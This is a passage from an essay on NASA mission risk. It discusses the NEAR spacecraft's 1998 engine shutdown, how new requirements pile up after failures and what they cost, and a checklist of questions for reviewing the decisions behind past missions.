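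Reviewers disagree about which successes were near misses. Ward treats NEAR as one of the best examples of cheap missions, partly because it landed on Eros although it wasn't designed to land. Lao, Mahr and Musani, writing for the Aerospace Corporation, mention NEAR among the failed or impaired missions that critics cite. In December 1998 its engine shut down during the manoeuvre meant to bring it to Eros, and controllers lost contact for about a day. The spacecraft recovered and arrived a year late. Both descriptions are accurate, and an agency that records the mission only as a success will miss the lessons of the engine shutdown.

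### Why requirements accumulate

Investigators are usually asked what would have prevented a particular loss, and there is nearly always a check that would have. They are rarely asked which existing checks made no difference. According to Government Executive's *Midcourse Correction* (2000), that year's reviews included 30 requirements for NASA to meet by January 2001 and ten more by January 2005, covering risk management, processes and Shuttle upgrades.

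Each new requirement may be sensible alone, but together they take money from other missions. Suppose a loss leads to ten new checks that each add 1 per cent to the cost of a mission. The budget that used to buy ten missions now buys about nine, so a 70 per cent chance of success would have to rise to 77 per cent to keep the number of successes the same. If missions already succeed 95 per cent of the time, the checks can't make up for the lost missions, because the chance of success would have to exceed 100 per cent. They could be worthwhile in that case only if a failure did a great deal of harm beyond the loss of the mission.

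NASA has removed requirements too, but mostly in occasional large reforms. It loosened its controls in the 1990s, tightened them after 1999, and simplified the rules for Class D missions from 2017. Cutting many rules at once makes it hard to know which mattered, and in the 1990s NASA lost useful reviews and experienced staff along with the paperwork. NASA would do better to record the failure that prompted each requirement, the requirement's cost, and a date for deciding whether to keep it.

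### Questions to ask about a past decision

A reviewer can put these questions to a success as well as to a failure:

- What chance of failure did the team write down before the flight, and what evidence did it have? If it wrote nothing, the result cannot show whether the estimate was good.
- Would experienced engineers make the same choice from the same documents without knowing the result? An agency can test this by hiding the ending from some of its reviewers.
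- Did the new technique cause the failure, or did something around it, such as a ground program, a wiring mistake or an untested setting?
- Which check would have caught the problem, and why did the team leave it out? Choosing to skip an expensive test with little chance of finding anything is different from running out of time.
- Did similar warnings appear on missions that succeeded?
- How much of a success depended on luck, and would the mission have survived if the same fault had come an hour earlier or on the other side of the planet?
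- Which other spacecraft share the flaw, and can anyone still repair them?
- Did the spacecraft send back enough data to establish the cause? If it did not, any new rule rests on a guess.
- What will a proposed new requirement cost across all future missions, and how many past losses would it have prevented besides this one?
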